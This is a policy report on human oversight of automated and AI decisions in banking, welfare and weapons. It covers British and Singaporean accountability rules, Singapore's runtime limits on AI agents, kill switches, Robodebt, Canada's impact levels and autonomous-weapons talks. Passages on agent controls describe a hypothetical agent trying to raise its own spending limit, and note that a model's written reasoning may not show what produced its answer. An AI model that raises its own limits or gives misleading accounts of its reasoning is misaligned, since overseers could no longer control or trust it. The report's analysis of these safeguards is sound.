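British regulators can penalise a senior manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers but reversed this before the provision took effect. British managers are therefore better protected than employers in Colorado, who have to show that a score their staff saw did not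 materially influence a decision.

Suppose a supplier's update changes how a bank's software reads applicants' income, and the software wrongly refuses hundreds of loans. The head of lending would not be required to have seen any of the refusals. Regulators would want to know whether she had the update tested, whether she received figures on refusals and how quickly she acted when they rose. She may delegate this work, but she must choose a suitable person and supervise them. Although the burden of proof is on the regulator, she would be wise to keep records.

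In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who bought an AI system and accepted the seller's assurances about it could face a similar one.

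### What British regulators said in 2026

In May the trade site Risk.net reported, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had criticised human checks on individual outputs as an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before adopting the technology.

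Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, was less specific. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) told an industry audience on 24 June that accountability for regulated activities and outcomes "must remain clear", with "the right human oversight". He did not define the right oversight or criticise having a human in the loop, but he promised a publication on good and poor AI practice later in the year.

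Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed the question more directly on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions by themselves. She thought that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

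Breeden doubted that people could check every action, but she did not argue against human approval for selected ones, such as unusually large payments. She was also talking mostly about the near future. By her account, trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and shoppers who consulted an agent still usually made the purchase themselves. Her objection differs from the one Risk.net reported from officials in May, who doubted that checking outputs controls the risk.

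Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that the Bank saw a need for special AI regulation, after years of insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech is more tentative. Breeden said only that central banks must keep asking whether rules that apply to every technology are still enough. The Bank was under some political pressure at the time. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden (2026) had rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

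Some people in the industry had already reached a similar view. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting where members, many of them experts from banks and technology companies, noted that keeping a human in the loop could become harder as firms adopted agents and moved them from back-office work into markets. Companies have an interest in this conclusion because they would save money if regulators asked for fewer human checks, but they are probably right about the speed of trading.

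### Singapore's guidelines

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities and to set the institution's risk appetite, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution also remains accountable for AI that another company develops or runs for it.

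The draft of November 2025, as described by Fintech News Singapore, lists human oversight among the controls for AI, along with data management, fairness, explainability, testing and monitoring. Institutions were to keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate the risk of each by its impact, its complexity and how much they relied on it. The controls, including human oversight, were to be in proportion to how significant the risk was. A bank could therefore let staff use a tool for summarising internal meetings with little supervision, but would need stronger controls on one that approves mortgages. According to the legal news site Mondaq, institutions that had not integrated AI into their business would need only basic policies under the draft.

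Unlike the EU's AI Act, this approach can cover uses that nobody thought to put on a list. Its weakness is that each bank rates its own systems. A bank could give a credit model a lower rating by arguing that it relies less on the model because an officer signs every decision, even if the officer never disagrees with the model. Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. MAS would have to examine what the officer does before accepting the bank's rating.

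The guidelines take effect in two stages, and institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over an AI system's life cycle and the institution's capability to manage AI. The draft put human oversight among the life-cycle controls, so banks probably have until 2028 to arrange it. Boards will have to accept responsibility for AI risks a year earlier. This order makes sense insofar as a bank must find and rate its systems before it can decide which need a reviewer. But customers will wait up to twice as long for the second group of protections as they would have under the draft, which proposed a single 12-month transition period.

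Breaking guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence and does not by itself lead to a fine, although MAS considers compliance when it assesses an institution's risk. Singapore also relies on guidelines, issued in 2020, to make financial institutions identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. The British regime has a firmer legal basis because Parliament gave regulators the power to penalise individual managers who fail to take reasonable steps.

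### When an agent's action needs a person

The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Meanwhile, it has worked with banks and technology companies on a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published as a white paper on 3 July 2026. According to *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the reasoning behind SAFR is that agents work too fast for people to intervene in practice, so institutions need to set limits in advance and have software apply them in real time.

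Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, divides SAFR into what an agent is authorised to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records it keeps. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions SAFR might cover.

A bank's AI agent might pay invoices for a small company, with authority to pay known suppliers up to S$10,000 each. If it proposed to pay a regular supplier S$6,000, the software would confirm that the payment was within the limits, record the check and let the payment through. A proposed payment of S$40,000, or one to a bank account the supplier had never used, would wait for a person to review it. The software would block any attempt by the agent to raise its own limit. A person would therefore decide on some payments (in the loop) and at most monitor the rest (on the loop).

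Having people review only some actions could save a great deal of work. If agents at a bank proposed 50,000 actions a day and 1% needed review, 500 reviews of two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, or a day's work for about two employees. Checking every action would take more than 200 employees. The bank could reduce the work further by raising the S$10,000 limit, so the limit it chooses is a measure of how much risk it will tolerate.

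A bank that sets these limits only to protect itself will send large payments and loans for review but issue refusals without it. SAFR's general structure would also allow the bank to send every refusal to a person, but the bank would have to choose to do so. Baker McKenzie notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS made no commitment when asked whether the framework could become mandatory.

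Ravi Menon, former head of MAS, made a good case in November for firm limits on AI agents. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes him asking why anyone would give an agent more freedom than an experienced portfolio manager. Investment firms already restrict what their managers may buy and how much they may risk. An agent arguably needs tighter restrictions because it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

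To enforce limits on an AI agent, a bank also needs to know when the agent is acting. If a customer gives her password to an agent, the bank may see only an ordinary login and have no reason to apply the agent's limits. MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned customers in November against sharing their passwords with agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check an agent's identity and authority.

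### What limits, monitoring and kill switches can miss

Limits stop actions that are too large or of the wrong kind, but they miss errors that look normal. The invoice agent could pay S$6,000 to the right supplier for goods that never arrived. It could also pay a S$90,000 bill in ten instalments of S$9,000 unless the bank had also capped the daily total.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single payment shows, such as a sudden rise in refusals. It works less well when errors are varied or build up slowly. One member of the Bank of England's consortium suggested that firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, because errors in its outputs could become hard to detect.

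A bank that monitors only its own agents can also miss a danger to the market. If agents at 20 banks respond to bad news by selling the same bonds, each bank may see trades within its limits while the price collapses. Breeden gave such common reactions as a reason to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. The Bank is experimenting with simulations to learn which features make agents follow one another. Using different models may not solve the problem, since shared dependencies could still cause firms to fail together, as the consortium's members noted.

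Logs help a bank work out what happened and compensate people, but only after the event and only if somebody reads them. Language models can also record their reasoning step by step, which one consortium member thought could help firms see how a decision had evolved. An investigator should treat such a record with some caution, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

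A kill switch stops a system. British rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The American firm Knight Capital showed why in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the American securities regulator, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the correct code from working servers.

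At that rate, someone who took two minutes to decide whether to press the button would have cost the firm $20 million. An automatic switch would be quicker but might go off when nothing was wrong. Some consortium members pointed out that stopping a system can also do damage. For example, a switch that shuts down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. A bank therefore needs another way to make those payments before it can safely use the switch.

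Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a collapse. She presented this as a topic for research rather than a plan. Markets already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. A pause gives people time to think, but it also prevents investors from selling when they most want to.

### Who takes the blame

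In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

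One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Elish thought public attention to the pilots' mistakes obscured how automation had left them with little practice flying by hand. The Uber crash in Arizona also fits her description. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

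At a bank, a junior analyst might have two minutes to decide whether to release each payment that an agent has flagged. If she releases a fraudulent one, she is recorded as the person who approved it. Holding senior managers accountable helps because it directs attention to the executive who set the two-minute limit and could have hired more analysts or given the agent less authority. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that executive has more causal power than the analyst, and can demand whatever information the analyst lacks.

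It doesn't remove the problem, though, because the British regime also includes conduct rules for most bank employees. Regulators can take action against junior staff under those rules, and the bank can dismiss the analyst whatever regulators do. A careful investigator would need to ask what she could have noticed in two minutes.

A senior manager could also take the blame for a supplier's system that she had little control over. Consortium members complained that firms often know little about how AI companies design their models and get short notice of changes. But an executive is much better placed than the analyst or the Uber driver. She can insist on tests, negotiate for more notice or refuse to buy the system, and the bank pays her partly to take this responsibility. If only a few AI companies sell what every bank needs, refusing is less realistic, and the case for regulators to supervise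 those companies directly is stronger. Rathi said that the regime for critical third parties, which allows British regulators to do this for designated suppliers, was becoming more important than ever.

### The customer who wants a review

A more serious objection is that a senior manager answers to the regulator, not to the customer. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1% of the 100,000 loan applications it decides each year. If the bank has tested the software, monitors it and considers that error rate acceptable, the head of lending may well have taken reasonable steps, even though no manager has to look at the 1,000 wrongly refused applications.

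Other laws give British customers some protection. If the refusal was solely automated, they can demand human intervention under the rules that replaced Article 22 of the GDPR. They can also complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can examine whether the bank treated them fairly, but generally lets the bank decide whether to lend.

Singapore's data protection law gives customers no comparable right to have a person review an automated decision. MAS's 2018 principles on AI in finance state that customers should be able to appeal against such decisions and request a review. The principles are not binding, so a refused applicant depends largely on the bank's willingness to follow them.

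As with rejected job applicants, reviewing cases on request would probably take far less time than reviewing every decision in advance. The records that SAFR proposes could improve these reviews by showing the reviewer what the software checked before it acted, but the reviewer would still need the authority to approve the loan.

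## Australia's Robodebt scheme and government decisions without officials

Australian welfare recipients, unlike bank customers in Singapore, had a legal right to have automated decisions reviewed. That right did little for most of the 526,000 people from whom the government claimed unlawful debts under the scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, and the government ended it only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

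Robodebt compared two sets of records and did simple division, without using machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The duties that the EU's AI Act places on public bodies probably wouldn't apply to such a system, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

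### How an average became a debt

The Department of Human Services compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients declared. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in which the person had supposedly worked. But the law based benefits on what someone actually earned each fortnight, as the commission's overview explains (reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

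Suppose a student with no earnings receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from July to December. In January she leaves the benefit and starts a job, earning A$26,000 by the end of the Australian tax year in June. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

If her employer gave the whole tax year as her period of work, the system would divide A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assign A$1,000 of earnings to each. Income at that level would have cut her benefit by A$450 a fortnight. She received the benefit for 13 fortnights, so the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would owe A$6,435.

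Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, points out on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that assuming steady earnings works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Some people who answered the department's letter went online and confirmed their employer's annual figure because it was correct, and the system then averaged it. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had put through the online system.

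In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging might be unlawful. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

### The checks that officials stopped making

Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to say more precisely what it had paid and when.

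The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three tax years. At the old rate, officials would have needed 43 years to review them. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, fast enough to finish in 43 weeks. The expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process, so the department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters and told its officers to send people to the website.

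Recipients now had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Letters also went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. When people did not respond, the system used averaging, so someone who had moved house could first hear of the debt from a debt collector.

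CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the commission found "removing the human element" to be a key factor in the harm. Removing the inquiries that officers used to make did contribute to it. But the department had also run a manual version of the scheme in 2015, in which staff handled the cases and still relied on the employer's figure if nobody replied. An official who doesn't have to find out when someone worked can approve the same false debt as the software. The British duty to make reasonable inquiries is aimed at this fault, which a rule requiring an official to sign each debt would not address.

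### Who paid and who took the blame

The scheme raised 794,000 debts, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, according to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). That is about A$3,300 per person. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and Carney puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

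Some recipients had won tribunal appeals by early 2017, but each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt. The formula stayed in use, and the debts continued for almost three more years. Carney argues that the government gamed the tribunal system to avoid accountability, and that welfare departments have long treated rulings against them as applying only to the case at hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal publish first-instance rulings with important legal conclusions, and that departments tell senior officials about significant ones.

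The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two senior public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution because key admissions they had made to the inquiry could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

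The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development when he was social services minister. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* names all four. Separately, the public service commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

The NACC's findings against the two officials concerned deliberate deception. Under Britain's rules for senior bankers, a manager can be fined merely for failing to take reasonable steps. Under a similar test, an official who ran Robodebt honestly but never made sure that averaging was lawful might also have been held accountable.

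### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms.

Australia still has no framework regulating automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, and the government committed to developing it in July 2026 (techpartner.news, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would provide a right to a fast review and mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions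 (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Private members' bills seldom pass in Australia without government support.

Some smaller changes have gone ahead. A new tribunal has replaced the old one and can refer cases that raise wider problems, though Carney notes that nobody yet knows how well this will work. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information the programs use. This duty doesn't require anyone to tell a recipient that software decided her case, so she would have to look up the policy.

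Departments that want new legislation must also follow the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which states that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented Robodebt, because social security law already allowed the department to have computers make decisions. The department lacked authority to calculate debts from averages.

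Similar failures have continued. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that automated suspensions and cancellations of unemployment payments had not kept up with changes in the law. According to Carney, the employment department has since promised to involve public servants in all of these sanctions. In aged care, according to Chaney, an algorithm determined older people's funding for most of a year, and officials could not override it. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

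An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that even a tribunal could only order a new assessment, after which the system would decide again. Such an appeal can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a bad formula. In iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, former human rights commissioner Ed Santow raises a similar objection to a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. He says the bill would let a minister automate decisions that normally need human judgment, and would make those decisions harder to review.

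Carney tests the reforms by imagining a lawful scheme otherwise identical to Robodebt. The court could stop Robodebt because averaging contradicted the Social Security Act. If Parliament had first changed the Act to permit averaging, the same student would have received the same bill, but a challenge on that ground would have failed. Carney doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended such a scheme under the old system, and thinks the reformed system still reacts too slowly to errors on this scale.

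### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has had rules on automated decisions since 2019. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says they apply to a system that makes a decision or helps an official make one, even if the official makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its software as decision support, as many British employers did.

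Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire about its likely effects and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for this. The answers place the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | May software decide alone? |
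|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Likely to be reversible, and short-term | Yes |
| III | Hard to reverse, and ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and permanent | No, a person must make the final decision |

People must be told that a system is involved and given a meaningful explanation of the decision. Experts must also review systems at level II or above. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists better transparency, stronger accountability for senior staff, and more testing and monitoring among the improvements.

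The scale considers the effects on the person, which a bank's own risk rating may ignore. But a department answers the questions about its own system and has a reason to choose answers that lead to level II. Officials expecting large savings from Robodebt might well have described a debt as easy to reverse, since recipients could go online and correct it. The directive is also government policy rather than an act of parliament, so departments are accountable for breaches mainly to the government itself.

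### Germany, Sweden and Finland

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment (Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces the text). An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, for example whether to close a restaurant that has broken a hygiene rule. It has a margin of judgment when it must apply a broad standard, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post, and courts largely accept its assessment.

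Welfare benefits come under a separate provision in Germany's social code. Software may decide a case alone if there is no reason for an official to deal with it individually. The authority must also consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic process would have missed. If a student wrote back that she had started work in January, the authority should therefore take that into account. It is less clear whether an official would have to step in if she never replied.

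These limits may loosen. A bill in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, proposed letting authorities issue decisions entirely by automatic means, without either of the federal conditions.

Sweden already has such a rule. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The section doesn't exclude discretionary decisions or require a separate law for each use of automation. Sweden relies instead on the safeguards that apply to every official decision, mainly the duty to give reasons and the right to appeal.

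The Swedish rule may not satisfy the SCHUFA ruling, under which such a law must give people a right to human intervention. Section 28 does not mention this right, though an ordinary appeal arguably provides it.

Finland chose a middle course. Its parliament has added a chapter on automated decisions to the country's procedure act, as Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd* records. The bill's text, in the City of Helsinki's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, requires software to follow processing rules that officials have set in advance, which in effect excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. The authority must also decide beforehand which circumstances need individual consideration and exclude cases with those circumstances from the automatic process. A person must handle any request to reconsider a decision.

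Each approach would have caught some of Robodebt's false debts and missed others:

| Main control | Debts it could have caught | Debts it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides (Canada, levels III and IV) | Those where the official asked when the person had worked | Those where the official saw only the annual total |
| Limits on which cases software may decide (Germany, Finland) | Those of people with irregular earnings, if officials recognised the problem in advance | All of them, if officials thought the calculation was routine |
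| Reasons and appeal (Sweden) | Those that people contested | Those of people who paid, gave up or never saw the letter |
| Independent audit (recommended in Australia) | All those produced by the faulty formula | Isolated mistakes in individual files |

Auditing looks like the strongest form of oversight here because Robodebt's main fault was the same in every case. An auditor who compared 100 averaged debts with the recipients' payslips would probably have found the fault within weeks, and could have done so during the pilots. Someone with the power to stop the scheme would still have had to act on the finding. In 2017 ministers knew from the newspapers that many debts were demonstrably wrong, but defended the scheme.

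### Consistency and hardship

The usual case for automating government decisions is that software is faster, cheaper and more even-handed. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate committee's report on AI, lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits. Consistency matters in welfare because two officials may look at the same late form, and one may accept the excuse while the other stops the payment. A person may lose out simply because she was less articulate or because the official disliked her.

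Robodebt was consistent in that it applied one formula to everybody. It would have calculated the same fortnightly income for a student who earned A$26,000 after leaving the benefit as for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight while receiving it and declared nothing. Only the second person had been overpaid. Software treats similar people alike only if its data includes the facts that make them similar, and the department's records didn't show when people had worked.

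Better data can solve part of this problem without an official. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, so a system can often use actual pay dates and rely less on averages. With that data, automating the calculation is reasonable if someone audits it and people can correct the record. When information is missing or disputed, somebody still has to establish the facts, as the compliance officers once did.

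Assessing hardship is harder to automate because it often depends on circumstances that no form covers. For example, a woman who owes A$3,000 may also be leaving a violent partner who controls her bank account. The Royal Commission thought human discretion vital in social security, and Carney quotes its view that ideally there would be human oversight and, in some cases, a person would make the final decision. The Commission also recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt.

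Officials also vary in sympathy, so some people will be treated more kindly than others. Written guidance and a right of appeal can narrow those differences but not remove them. Without officials' discretion, though, everyone whose trouble the rules didn't foresee would be refused. The case for consistency is stronger when calculating how much someone owes, because that has a right answer. Even if software does that calculation, a government can keep officials to decide whether and how fast to collect the debt from a person in difficulty.

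This would cost less than going back to checking every file by hand, because many people could pay or correct an error without help. The cost would still be considerable if the government sent 20,000 letters a week. A department that can't afford staff to answer the replies could send fewer letters.

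## Human judgment over weapons

A mistaken air strike, unlike a false welfare debt, cannot be reversed. Canada's rules for federal agencies require a person to make the final decision when its effect on someone is irreversible, but no such rule binds armed forces in general. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the main American policy calls for human judgment without requiring anyone to approve each strike.

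### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have told other governments that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, and that judgment doesn't mean manual control. An officer can exercise it by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to use a weapon. A ship's captain, for example, may judge that no friendly aircraft are nearby and switch on a gun that fires at incoming missiles without her approving each shot. The directive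 doesn't require a human on the loop either, so it can allow a drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses contact with its operator.

Most of the directive's safeguards apply before anyone uses the weapon. The military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and senior officials must approve them again before troops receive them. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

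The directive is department policy, so the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The 2023 text seems to have remained in force at least until July 2026, when Noah Tan argued for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The Pentagon reportedly revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), the new text still requires people to initiate actions, but describes a future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes followed years of study. Life.ru (2026), another Russian outlet, attributes the story to Bloomberg. These accounts are second-hand, so the doctrine's exact wording is uncertain.

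The senior reviewers may soon have much more to review. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal Pentagon memo then set near-term deadlines for work on it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

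### What "meaningful human control" would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. The ICRC's main worry, set out in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, is that people who launch an autonomous weapon probably won't know exactly whom or what it will hit. The ICRC therefore wants to limit such weapons' targets, where and for how long they operate, and how unpredictable they may be.

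The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time the weapon strikes.

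The ICRC's position is closer to the American one than its wording suggests. Neither requires a person to approve every shot, and both let a person set limits within which a weapon chooses its target. The ICRC would fix some of those limits by treaty, whereas the directive leaves them to commanders and the Pentagon's reviewers.

Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whom Wilson and colleagues cite, raises three problems with the idea of control: compliance, dignity and responsibility. The compliance problem is that a commander with perfect control of a weapon can still use it to break the law.

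### What governments decided in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed a requirement for control and human judgment among those elements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting.

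The group also agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by calling an autonomous mode a secondary feature. The definition leaves out attacks on a specific group of targets that people have picked. It would exclude an attack on one enemy tank column selected by a commander, but would cover a weapon told to attack any tank it finds.

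States agreed on the wording without settling how much control it requires. Turkey stated for the record that the wording does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Italy interpreted control as something people can exercise indirectly. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. The ICRC had urged states a few weeks earlier to keep that guidance.

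Russia argued at the same meeting that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. In an earlier paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon somebody could switch off would not be covered.

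Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol at the review conference in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

When the conference ended on 21 November, states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They did not give it a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and they postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it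 "watered-down".

Both descriptions are fair. The group now has a task beyond discussion, but a state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

### One strike, approved in 48 minutes or 20 seconds

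Suppose AI software analyzes drone video and phone signals, identifies a warehouse as an enemy ammunition store and recommends bombing it, and a commander must decide whether to approve the strike. The laws of war require her to do everything feasible to verify that the warehouse is a military target. She must also call off the attack if she expects the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

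If an officer who signs strike orders receives ten AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 minutes for each. She can send a drone for another look, ask an analyst where the identification came from and perhaps learn that displaced families sleep in the targeted warehouse. If she receives 240, she has two minutes for each, enough to check the address against a list of protected sites and little else. If she receives 1,440, she has 20 seconds for each, but her signature appears on the order just as it does in the other two cases.

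More time helps only if she can use it to learn something. If her screen shows a week-old photograph and a confidence score of 94%, she could stare at them for 48 minutes without discovering the families. She may not know what the 94% measures, and she may follow the AI's advice even when it is wrong, as clinicians often do in much calmer surroundings. Adding commanders wouldn't solve this unless the army also added analysts and drones.

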